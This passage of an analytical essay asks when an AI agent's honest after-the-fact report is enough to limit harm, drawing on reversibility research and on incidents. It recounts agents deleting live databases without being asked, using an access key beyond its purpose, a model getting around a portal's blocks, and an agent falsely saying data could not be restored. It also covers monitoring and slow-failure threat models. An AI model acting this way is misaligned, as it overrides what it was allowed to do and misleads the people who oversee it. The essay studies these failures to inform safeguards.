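- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state, as when a traveller cancels a ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost, such as a settled payment or the deletion of the only copy of some data.

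The name of the first class, "idempotent", is a little misleading. An action is usually called idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and the formula in the paper expresses exactly that. Deleting a file passes this test, since deleting it again changes nothing. But the argument relies on the stricter condition that the action leaves the world as it was.

The two schemes also classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put intended messages to outsiders in R4. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time but not the disclosure of an attached list of salaries, so the class depends on the email's content as well as the tool. Zhai and colleagues' four classes also have no separate category for damage that only another person can repair, which Waghmare and Sufi's longer scheme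 puts in R3.

Zhai and colleagues derive what they call the irreversibility cost principle from their classes of action. It applies when an agent has already taken an action that conflicts with what the user now wants. If the action changed nothing, there is nothing to undo. If it has an exact inverse, the user bears the time and expense of running the inverse, which are usually small. If it is compensable, some loss to the user is unavoidable, and if it is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions. A better planner, prompt or model doesn't help, because the action has already been taken.

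The principle follows directly from the definitions, with a one-line proof for each class, so it isn't a surprising finding about agents. A clever planner also has more options than the principle may suggest. It can avoid the action, and where several compensations exist, it may find a cheaper one. For example, if cancelling a flight costs €200 but moving it to another day costs €40, some cost is unavoidable, but it can be less than €200.

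Zhai and colleagues conclude that actions can be made easier to undo only by changing the tools and the order of work. For example, developers can add a cancel function, make actions reversible by default or put off irreversible steps. Like a good planner, an honest report can help people find the easiest remedy, perhaps before it expires, but it can't supply a remedy that the tools don't offer.

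The paper also defines a reversibility ratio, the share of the tools available for a task that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. If nine of an agent's twelve tools fit this description, its ratio is 0.75. If the tools classed as R0 and R1 are taken to fit it, the registry's 536 tools have a ratio of about 0.68.

Giving the agent twelve more tools that only read files would raise this ratio from 0.75 to 0.875 without making any of its actions safer. Zhai and colleagues also infer that, at a ratio of 0.75, an average run of 100 actions contains at least 25 with unavoidable costs. This assumes that agents use all their tools equally often, which they don't. An agent that reads 99 files and makes one payment has taken only one such action, though that payment may ruin the company.

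One proposed way to limit the remaining losses is to go back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. If an agent planning a trip has completed ten steps and booked a hotel in the wrong city at step four, it returns to the end of step three. Going back further would waste good work, and going back less far would leave the wrong booking in place. In 1,008 runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks, this method produced results about as good as starting over, which wasted 14.6 times as many completed steps.

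But the procedure undoes everything from step four onwards, including steps that were fine. If the agent bought suitable travel insurance at step seven, the procedure cancels it and the agent has to buy it again. Restoring a whole file has the same drawback. The longer it takes someone to point out the mistake, the more good work can be lost.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its database with Railway, the hosting company with the three backup schedules. Most details of the first day come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted on X the day after the deletion.

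On Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent was working in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for trying out changes. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it ran into login details that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a "volume", a unit of storage at Railway. It looked for an access key and found one in an unrelated file. The company had created that key to manage web addresses, and Crane says nobody there knew it also allowed deletions.

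The agent sent one command to delete a volume that held the live database and its backups, and both disappeared within about nine seconds. Railway confirms the central facts in its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a key on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, meaning one in live use.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. He also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. In the reply he quotes, the agent wrote "I guessed instead of verifying". It said it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked whether the live system used the same volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. It added that nobody had asked it to delete anything. Railway's account supports what the agent said it did, but the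 only evidence for why it did so is the agent's own explanation.

On Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental offices had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored its service from a three-month-old backup. Crane describes spending the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. He wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data more than 30 hours after the deletion.

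The deletion could be undone. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, though the post shown in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) is dated Monday 27 April, perhaps because of time zones. Crane said that Cooper got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out, and Cooper told ABC News that his team did it 30 minutes after connecting with Crane.

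The half hour is hard to reconcile with Crane's first post, which quotes a reply from Cooper to his early messages and later complains that Cooper hasn't responded publicly. Most likely the repair took half an hour once the right people were talking to each other, and getting them to that point took the rest of the roughly two days. If so, a faster or fuller confession from the agent would have done little to change when PocketOS got its data back.

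Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware says the data returned "apparently in full". Both statements seem to rely on the two companies' own accounts. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, still lists significant data loss. That was a fair description on Saturday but is probably out of date.

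The data survived because Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. Abdelwahab also explains that the deletion made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable, but doesn't say outright which copy Railway restored. Crane had good reason to fear the data was lost for good, since according to Railway's documentation, as he quotes it, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The agent also called deleting a volume "irreversible" in its confession, which turned out to be wrong in this case.

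A record of the earlier state existed, but PocketOS couldn't restore it without Railway, which suggests R3 in Waghmare and Sufi's terms. Outsiders had also acted on the changed state by then. Customers had gone through a Saturday without bookings, and recovering the records on Sunday didn't undo that. Any reservations entered over the weekend existed only in the stopgap database, so restoring Friday's version over it would have erased them unless someone merged the two.

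Crane learned a good deal from the confession and could warn others about keys with more power than their owners realise, and about agents that guess. But the confession restored nothing, and he already knew about the deletion when he asked the agent for it.

A different tool would have helped much more. According to Abdelwahab, anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but deletions through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too. If the delay had been in place on Friday, Crane could probably have cancelled the deletion himself that afternoon, even if the agent had made the same wrong guess and written the same confession.

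### Replit, July 2025

In the summer of 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. Nine days into the project, the agent deleted his live database. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces a post from 18 July in which Lemkin wrote that the deletion had happened the day before, during a code freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing.

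Many of the details come from the agent. When Lemkin questioned it, it said that it had panicked at empty database results and run a command without permission, deleting records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Fortune (2025) quotes it as writing "I destroyed months of work in seconds", but the project was only nine days old, though some of the data may have been older. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the deletion had happened.

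Lemkin then looked for a way to restore his database. The agent told him that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier checkpoint, did not cover databases. This was false. On 18 July, in the same series of posts, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked.

Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune writes that Lemkin did so "manually", while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, an article reposted on a Spanish university's blog, credits Replit. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* reported that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost, which is close to what the agent had claimed. The simplest explanation is that Lemkin used Replit's own rollback function after the agent had told him it wouldn't work. That would make both Fortune and the reposted article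 roughly right, and it fits Masad's statement that Replit had backups and a one-click restore. The only evidence that all the data came back is Lemkin's own statement.

The agent may not have been lying. SaaStr calls the agent's statement deception, but the same article says that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback, and Masad said much the same. If the agent believed what it told Lemkin, its statement was honest but inaccurate. Either way, Lemkin could have given up on data that he was able to restore with one click.

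The Stack (2025) was less sympathetic to Lemkin. It pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already said that a rollback includes database changes, and suggested that he should have read it before believing the agent. It also noted that he hadn't published his full prompts, and that "production" was a grand word for a test project. These are fair points about how much was at stake, but a user who has worked through an agent for nine days will naturally ask it how to repair the damage, and many won't think to check the answer.

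A false statement of this kind can do more harm the longer someone believes it. Replit's rollback discards every change made after the chosen checkpoint. Suppose Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer and spent a week retyping the records and improving the app. When he discovered the rollback, he would have had to choose between the original data and the week's work, or find someone to combine them. SaaStr says the false information "nearly prevented data recovery".

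According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a checkpoint includes the conversation with the agent as well as the files and connected databases. Rolling back to a point before a deletion may therefore also remove the agent's admission from the text it works from. Lemkin had taken screenshots, so people could still read the admission, but the agent might have had no record of it.

Lemkin was better placed than Crane because he could restore the data himself. Replit currently allows only people who can already edit the database to restore it. There are no reports that an outsider had used the damaged version. By Waghmare and Sufi's standard, the loss of the records was probably close to R1, apart from any good work that the rollback discarded, but the agent had presented it as R4.

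In response, Replit began separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent trying things out couldn't reach customer data. It also said it would make the agent search the company's documentation. Agents generally lack this kind of information about their tools. Waghmare and Sufi note that MCP's standard labels can mark a tool as read-only or destructive but don't cover how to reverse its effect, who may do so or how long it remains possible.

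Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers* describes another case from the same month in which a challenge would have been sensible. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the company Cyware, asked Google's Gemini coding tool to move some files, and they vanished. The agent called this an "irreversible failure", but it also said that it had sent the files to an unknown location and that security restrictions kept it from searching outside the project folder. The files may have been gone, but the agent had no way of checking.

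## The conditions under which a later report is enough

Lemkin got his data back although his agent had wrongly told him that he couldn't, while PocketOS waited about two days for its data although its agent had confessed. So a true report isn't always necessary for a repair, and it isn't enough by itself. What else it takes becomes clearer if one writes out the argument for relying on later reports premise by premise. A later report is enough to keep the harm from an agent within acceptable limits if:

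1. The agent knows that what it did was harmful or unwanted.
2. It reports this truthfully and completely, without anyone having to ask the right question.
3. Someone reads the report, understands it and has the power to act on it.
4. The response really changes what the agent does later.
5. The harm done before then is bearable.
6. Whatever people must restore is still within its recovery window.

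If all six premises hold, a later report is enough, because people learn of the harm, stop it, restore what they need and live with the rest. But any one premise can fail while the other five hold, and modest doubts about each add up. If each held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all six would hold only 53% of the time. For all six to hold 90% of the time, each would have to hold about 98% of the time. In practice the failures tend to occur together, since people are more likely to misunderstand an incomplete report, so all six would hold somewhat more often than 53% of the time.

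### What the agent knows and says

Suppose an agent runs the payroll for 340 people using last year's tax table. Every month it reports "payroll complete, no errors". The payroll manager reads each report within the hour, could load the right table in minutes, and has until the end of the tax year to correct the payslips. Nobody loses much in the meantime. But the reports don't tell the manager about the mistake, so the agent keeps using the old table. Making the agent more honest wouldn't help, because it hasn't detected the mistake.

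An agent may also know what it did but not that anyone minds. Suppose it needs a meeting room and cancels a colleague's standing booking, which looks unused. It doesn't mention this afterwards because it considers the cancellation routine. The company could ask the agent to report every action, but someone would then have to search the list for the ones that matter.

A report can be incomplete even if every statement in it is true. For example, a finance clerk might ask an agent each evening whether any payments failed. The agent truthfully answers no. It knows that it paid forty suppliers twice, but it doesn't say so because the clerk didn't ask. Its report isn't honest, because it leaves out a mistake that the clerk could still fix by writing to the suppliers this week to get the money back. Better questions would help only with the kinds of fault that the clerk has already thought of.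 The clerk also can't assume that the answers will be complete, given how often models answered dishonestly in Wang and colleagues' tests.

### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's statement about an incident in June 2026. The company was running an experimental model that it had never intended to release, without the full set of safeguards in its public products. The model was looking up government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. When it had trouble finding the figures, it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files. The portal held aggregate statistics, not patients' records.

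*Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the site's blocks had told the agent "no" and that it had found a way around them. It is unclear whether the agent took the blocks for a prohibition or just a technical obstacle, and therefore whether it knew it had done anything unwanted.

No report by the agent is publicly known. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), OpenAI identified the activity in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation work after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. The agent may have written something at the time that OpenAI hasn't published, but according to the public accounts, OpenAI discovered the activity through the later review.

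The human part of the delay is unusually well documented because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. The Australian Computer Society's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* turns them into a timeline. The break-in happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The durations in this table are calculated from that timeline.

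| What had to happen | When it happened (Australian time) | Time since the previous step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI finds and records the intrusion | By 12 August | About 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | About 29 days |
| The agency's security team sees the email | 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | 35.5 hours |
| The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 15 September, 6 p.m. | A little over 4 days |

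It took about 89 days to close the hole. If the agent had sent OpenAI a complete and honest report within a minute, it could have saved at most the first 54 days, because the other 35 didn't depend on the agent's honesty.

Saving the 54 days would also have required someone at OpenAI to read the confession. The company's review covered "billions" of runs. If one run in a million ended with an admission of misconduct, each billion runs would produce a thousand admissions. A small team could read those, but only if the company had given someone the job and the admissions could be found in the logs.

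According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI waited 29 days because it wanted to finish its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account, and it now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for its response as well as for the intrusion.

The email was incomplete despite the wait. OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. The agency repeated this in a briefing for its minister on 18 September, according to ACS. By the end of the month, OpenAI was saying that the model had retrieved credentials. OpenAI may well have believed the email when it sent it, in which case the email was honest though wrong. But an agency told there is no evidence that credentials were accessed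 has little reason to change them.

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which the agency checked once a day. It described a "security vulnerability", and the agency rated the incident as low in impact. That rating was defensible as a judgement about the data, and Albanese later called the incident "minor" in terms of personal privacy. But ministers were alarmed that an AI system had broken in without anyone telling it to, and a security team checking a tip about a flaw in an old portal may not have been looking for that. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

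The delay turned out to do little harm, mainly because the portal held only aggregate statistics. Anyone else who exploited the flaw during those 89 days would have found nothing more. If the portal had held patients' records, a prompt email would have let the agency warn the patients and close the hole, but the files would still have been read.

OpenAI has since shortened its own part of the delay. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports testimony by Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, that an alarm now goes off if a model under test uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said this let OpenAI warn the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. It isn't clear whether the 48 hours ran from the intrusion or from its discovery. OpenAI did this by monitoring its models rather than relying on them to report the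 intrusion.

The Australian government wants to speed up the next step with a legal duty. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) summarizes the 18 recommendations of an official review, including that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". If the deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, it would have shortened the 29 days but not the 54 during which OpenAI apparently didn't know. Such a deadline might even discourage companies from looking hard for incidents.

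The review seems to address something like this problem, because it suggests protecting companies that promptly disclose incidents and near misses. But it also suggests that the government consider a new crime for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The two proposals are compatible if searching old logs counts as a reasonable step. If what a company finds in those logs can be used to prosecute it, the company has less incentive to search them.

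### A response that changes later behaviour

Prompt and accurate information may still change nothing. MD5 is a formula that computes a short fingerprint of a file, which people used to check that nobody had altered the file. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Boaz Barak (2025) recalls that researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5 in 1996 and that practical attacks emerged in 2004, yet many systems still used it as late as 2020. The warnings were public and true, and many people could have acted on them.

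Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, uses the example to argue that good practices take time to adopt. He also points out that finding flaws in software is of little use without a way to send out reliable updates. Companies that run agents have the same problem. Suppose one copy of a billing agent reports that it has been wrongly waiving late fees. The administrator corrects that copy's instructions, but forty other copies still run on the old ones.

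Suppose an agent performs 10,000 actions a day, 1% of them are faulty, and each faulty action costs $5. The 100 daily faults cost $500. If the agent reports its faults and people correct the agent after seven days, the total cost is $3,500.

Now suppose the correction prevents only four faults out of five. The remaining faults cost $100 a day, or $35,800 over the rest of the year, about ten times what the week's delay cost. If a complete correction took 30 days, the total loss would be only $15,000. When harm is small and steady, then, it can be worth taking longer to produce a better fix, or switching the agent off while someone works on one.

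The surest fix may be to change the agent's environment rather than the agent. IT-Online reports that after the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI blocked live internet access in its research environments and gave the models stored copies of web pages instead. As long as the block holds, it doesn't matter much whether the models have learned to accept a refusal.

### Harm in the meantime

A quick and complete correction can still come too late for someone. For example, an agent that maintains a hospital's computers might restart the system that passes heart-monitor alarms to the nurses. It notices its mistake and reports it within a minute, and a technician has the system running again after five, with every setting as it was. The hospital then changes the agent's permissions so that this can't happen again. But during those five minutes, a patient's heart stopped and nobody came. The harm to that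 patient was unbearable, even though people could restore everything the agent had touched.

How much harm is bearable depends on how often it happens as well as who suffers it. If a new fault costing $500 a day appears every month and takes a week to correct, the losses come to $42,000 a year, even though every correction works.

The recovery window can also be too short for even diligent people to act in time. For example, suppose a security system overwrites deleted recordings after ten minutes. An agent deletes the wrong recording and reports it after two minutes, and a technician opens the storage system thirteen minutes later. A response within fifteen minutes is excellent for most purposes, but here the recording is already gone, even though nothing else went wrong in the meantime.

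The value of a report can drop abruptly when recovery has a deadline. Suppose a single action destroys data worth $2,000,000, and the company can recover 90% of it within 24 hours but nothing afterwards. If someone reports the action and someone acts on the report within those 24 hours, the company loses $200,000 instead of the full $2,000,000 it would lose if the report came later.

An agent that reports after one hour leaves people 23 hours to respond. That is plenty on a Tuesday, but on a Friday evening nobody may read the report until Monday. If the company responds in time in half of such cases, its average loss is $1,100,000. Raising the chance of a timely response from 50% to 60% would save an average of $180,000 per accident, so paying someone to read messages at weekends may be a better investment than making the agent more forthcoming.

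Even with a perfect response, the company loses $200,000, and a small company might not survive that. So those affected must be able to bear the harm that remains after people have restored what they can. If D is the damage by the time the response takes effect, R is what people can still restore at that point, and B is the most that those affected can bear, a later report is enough only if D − R ≤ B. An honest report helps by making the response earlier, which keeps D small and may keep R from dropping to zero, but it can't raise B.

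### What honesty removes and what it leaves

With many copies of an agent, D can reach its maximum almost at once. Suppose a thousand copies each cost the company $2,000 within an hour, and nobody reads the first report until the hour is over. The company loses $2,000,000, even though every copy reports honestly. If the loss is spread evenly over the hour, it is about $556 a second. Someone would have to stop every copy within about six seconds to limit the loss to $3,500, which is what the agent with the small faults cost in a week.

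This table shows the total loss for different response times, assuming the company can recover part of the deleted data but none of the money lost through the small faults or the thousand copies.

| Time until the response takes effect | 100 small faults a day | One large deletion | A thousand copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | Less than $1 | $200,000 | About $33,000 |
| 1 hour | About $21 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
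| 7 days | $3,500 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 1 year | $182,500 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

For the small faults, each hour saved is worth about $21, whether it is the first hour or the thousandth. For the large deletion, all that matters is whether people act within 24 hours. For the thousand copies, nothing that happens after the first hour changes the loss.

An honest report is most valuable for finding the bad actions among the good ones. If an action takes a minute to check, checking all 10,000 takes 167 hours, about a day's work for 21 people. An agent that truthfully lists its 100 faulty actions reduces this to an hour and 40 minutes. The list also includes faults that a reviewer might not have recognised.

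The advantage is smaller if people only need to notice that something is wrong. With 1% of the actions faulty, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one fault, so one person could catch the problem in a day's work without any help from the agent. But if the faults were a hundred times rarer and each cost a hundred times more, there would be one a day, costing $500. The damage per day would be the same, but a daily sample of 300 would have only a 3% chance of including the fault. An honest agent would report the first fault on the first day, while sampling would take about 33 days on average to find one, and the company would lose roughly $16,700 before anyone began a correction.

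With the large deletion, by contrast, nobody has to search for the damage, because the first person who needs the data will notice it is missing. The agent's report saves the time between when someone reads it and when someone would have noticed anyway. If the deletion happens on Friday night and nobody would otherwise open the archive until Monday, the report can reduce the loss from $2,000,000 to $200,000. If people notice within minutes, as they did at PocketOS, the report saves almost no time.

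### Barak's case for detection

Barak takes a more favourable view of finding out afterwards. One of the six thoughts he published in January 2025 is that "Detection is more important than prevention". He quotes Butler Lampson, a former colleague at Microsoft Research, who used to say that the alarm, not the lock, keeps burglars out of a house. By prevention Barak mainly means training a model to refuse harmful requests. He says he is leaving out hedges for readability, and he still calls prevention essential.

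His argument is mainly about people who misuse models. Someone who seriously wants to build a biological weapon won't give up just because a model refuses to help. They will combine public information, other people's help and partial answers from AI systems, so society has to find them before they succeed. The model also often can't tell who is asking. If 90% of the people who ask a biology question have good reasons and 10% don't, treating everyone the same means either turning away the 90% or helping the 10%.

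Detection also gives the defender more chances. An attacker only has to get past a model's refusals once, but has to escape a monitor's notice on every query. If each query has a 10% chance of exposing the attacker, someone who needs 50 queries has a 99.5% chance of being noticed. The threshold for flagging a query can also be lower than the threshold for refusing one, because flagging a harmless query only takes time to investigate, while refusing it denies a user help.

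Much of this also applies to agents that do small amounts of harm. Suppose a monitor flags 500 of an agent's 10,000 daily actions, including all 100 faulty ones. One person can review the flagged actions in about a day. Blocking them would stop the faults but also delay 400 good actions. If each fault costs $5, the company may reasonably prefer to allow all 500 and correct the agent later. Barak adds that watching systems in real use can reveal new kinds of risk "before they cause large-scale damage", which is true of harm that builds up slowly.

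The argument doesn't work when a single action does all the damage. The monitor has only one chance to catch it, so at the same 10% detection rate per action, there is a 90% chance that nobody notices. Even if a better monitor caught the $2,000,000 deletion every time, the company would still lose $200,000 if it responded within a day and the full $2,000,000 if it didn't. Catching someone who is building a weapon prevents the attack because they still have steps left to take, but by the time the monitor detects the deletion, the agent has already done all it needed to do.

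In his sixth thought, on whether humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence, Barak argues that very large attacks may be disproportionately hard, and that killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing as many in lots of smaller ones. If this held for agents too, most serious harm would come in small pieces, and a monitor would usually have time to respond. But in software, doing a lot of damage at once is often easier than doing it gradually. Deleting a storage volume takes one command, while deleting its files one at a time takes thousands. An agent looking for a quick or tidy solution has good reason to choose the single command.

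Lampson's alarm also doesn't deter an agent that makes a mistake. An alarm keeps burglars away partly because they know what they are doing and don't want to be caught. An agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy has no reason to hesitate. To protect the data from such a mistake, the company also needs either the lock or a second copy that the agent can't reach.

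## Slow harms that true reports can miss

If an agent wastes $500 a day and admits it, people have a good chance of stopping it within a week. Harm that outlasts the correction time leaves room for a response. But honest reporting is not always enough to deal with diffuse harm, because people respond only if a report shows them that something is wrong, and agents can report truthfully for years without any single report doing so.

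### Reports that nobody adds up

Suppose a telephone company's agent handles complaints and may offer small credits to keep customers happy. It gives a €4 credit in each of 900 conversations a day and records every one. Thirty team leaders split the records between them, so each sees about €120 a day in credits, which looks normal. The company loses €3,600 a day, or about €1.3 million a year, and nobody notices because nobody is responsible for adding up the credits across teams.

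Decisions that each look right can add up to a worse outcome. *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) includes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A community of just over a million people can give one member an extra year of life, or give each of a million others an extra minute. Many people would choose the year, though it contains only about half a million minutes. If the community chooses the year once for every member, each person gains a year. If it had chosen the minutes every time, each would have gained a million minutes, or about two years. A supervisor who read the million reports one by one might approve them all, and everyone would still end up with about a year less than they could have had.

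### Harm with many contributors

Unlike the telephone company, an agent may not have all the figures. Suppose 500 farms use agents to irrigate their fields from one underground reservoir, which rain refills by 4 million cubic metres a year. Each agent pumps 10,000 cubic metres a year and reports this accurately to its farmer. Together they pump 5 million, so the reservoir loses 1 million a year, and if it holds 20 million, it will run dry in 20 years. Each agent has data only on its own pumping, which is 0.25% of the refill. If a farmer asked whether the agent was draining the reservoir, the agent could honestly answer that it had no reason to think so.

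Parfit's "harmless torturers", from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), are a purer example. The New Statesman's retelling begins with one torturer who causes one victim agony by turning a dial from 1 to 1,000. In Parfit's variation, there are a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. *Harrassment, Racism, & "Harmless Torturers"* (Sanchez, 2014) quotes the central passage, in which each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand instruments. The victims all end up in severe pain, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

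A truthful torturer could report that he turned a thousand switches by one notch each and that no victim noticed. If he knows that 999 colleagues are doing the same, he has to say so, because an honest report includes everything he knows to matter. If he knows only about his own button, he has nothing to add. A supervisor who collects all the reports may still miss the harm, because a thousand statements of "no perceptible harm" seem to add up to no harm. She has to add up the notches instead, which come to a thousand for each victim.

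Parfit thought an act could be wrong because of its effects even if nobody can perceive them. His reason, as Shrader-Frechette (1987) explains, was that the act may belong to a set of acts that together cause perceptible harm. He also imagined a single torturer who adds one imperceptible shock to pain that comes almost entirely from natural causes, and he thought this torturer acts wrongly too. This torturer has no colleagues to report on, so he would have to know how much the victims were already suffering. Similarly, an irrigation agent would need to know about a drought as well as about the neighbours' pumps.

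The main objection is that the case is impossible. If the victims are in mild pain at the start and in agony at the end, their pain must get worse somewhere in between, so at least one notch must make a perceptible difference. The torturer responsible for that notch could then report the harm.

The usual reply is that pain can get worse in steps too small for the victim to notice. A victim may be unable to tell any notch from the next, such as 500 from 501, and still easily tell 500 from 550. So every notch can do some harm even though nobody can detect it by comparing adjacent notches.

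Someone who thinks that pain is only what the victim can notice won't accept this, but even on that view the torturer can't treat his act as harmless. Suppose each victim notices a change about once every 50 notches, at different points for different victims. One press then causes a noticeable change for about 20 of the thousand victims, and the torturer can't tell which. On average, he adds a thousandth of the full torture to each of a thousand people, which is as much pain in total as when he tortured one victim by himself. Shrader-Frechette argues that probabilistic risk assessment deals with such effects better than Parfit's appeal to sets of acts does. An agent could apply this by reporting its expected contribution to a harm, but only if someone has told it how the harm grows as contributions add up.

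### Moving standards and lost chances

People who see every figure can still miss a slow harm if they compare each figure only with recent ones. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to write the letters that patients take home. The managers want shorter letters and let the agent cut the length each month by up to 2% from the previous month. Every month the agent truthfully reports that it has stayed within the limit and that nobody has complained. After three years the letters are less than half their original length, and many no longer explain what to do about side effects. Doctors who would have rejected such letters at the start have got used to them. If the managers had instead limited the total cut to 10% of the original length, the agent would have reached that limit in the sixth month.

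The agent could easily make that comparison itself. But if it judges each letter by the only standard anyone gave it, it has no reason to think anything is wrong.

Slow change can also take away people's ability to respond. Suppose a company's twelve accountants can check a month's books in three working days. An agent does the bookkeeping well, so the company gradually lets the accountants go. Two accountants need 18 working days for the same check, which just fits into a month. When one of those two leaves, the other needs 36, so the company can no longer check every month's books, even though this departure looks just like the earlier ones.

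If the agent later reports that it has been booking sales tax wrongly since spring, the report will be true, but the people who receive it will no longer have the power to act on it. One of the six conditions for relying on a later report therefore fails. The correction time has grown from days to months, so harm that the company could once have stopped halfway can be complete before anyone corrects it. In this way, a long series of small changes can turn what would have been diffuse harm into concentrated harm.

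### Christiano on slow failure

Christiano considered this danger in *Low stakes alignment*, which defined the low-stakes setting. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change to government or infrastructure has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still cause a great deal of trouble there, because the situation could "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand".

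His argument assumes that small steps can add up to a large change, that people don't understand the steps, and that they therefore fail to stop them. An honest agent can make the second assumption false if it understands the steps itself and can explain them clearly enough for people to follow. A truthful 4,000-page explanation probably wouldn't help people understand.

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes a slow and a sudden kind of catastrophe. The slow one begins because trial and error works best on goals people can measure quickly. Reported crimes are easier to measure than actual crime, for instance, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources. AI systems widen the gap between the measured figure and the real goal because they can try far more ways of improving the figure. For a while, people notice when a measure goes wrong and replace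 it. Eventually that work becomes too complicated for them, so they leave it to systems that also pursue something measurable. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really will be getting richer for a while and a country that slows down will fall behind its rivals.

The argument has four main premises: AI systems favour what people can measure, these measures increasingly diverge from what people want, people can't see or repair the gap, and those who hold back lose out to competitors. If agents were honest, much of the third premise would no longer hold. In the later stages of Christiano's story, advisers manipulate investors into believing they have changed the world, and law enforcement hides its failures and suppresses complaints. He expects systems to get better at such manipulation by trial and error, but much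 of it would fail if the systems admitted what they were doing.

In a comment on the essay, Donald Hobson gives the example of a system told to reduce crime that makes the crime report form longer, so people report fewer crimes. He expects people to see through this quickly. But if they correct the system many times, it may end up with a method they don't notice. An honest system would tell them about each method it knew to be a trick, but not about one it had found by trial and error without knowing why it worked. Honesty also wouldn't remove the pressure to improve the figures or the competition between countries.

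Carl Shulman, another commenter, doubts that the slow failure would last. He argues that if AI systems were fairly well aligned, people would immediately use them to build better ones and to undo things like the maximisation of clicks on Facebook. If people had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose control almost completely. Christiano agrees that the slow part might look brief to an onlooker. Slow harm in his sense needs many steps, but fast systems could take them within a year or so, leaving people much less time to respond than the word "slow" suggests.

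### Accumulated damage and a modest shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent decline in humanity's prospects. The decisive kind comes from an abrupt, large event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. In the accumulative kind, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers its collapse. She compares this with greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total changes the climate.

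In her account, the last event can be modest because earlier damage has used up society's ability to absorb shocks. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent cuts the saline reserve by half a day's supply every quarter to save money, and each time truthfully reports that there was no shortage. After four years the reserve has fallen from ten days to two. A three-day transport strike, which the original reserve would have covered, now leaves the hospital without saline for a day. If other hospitals use similar agents, it can't borrow saline from them.

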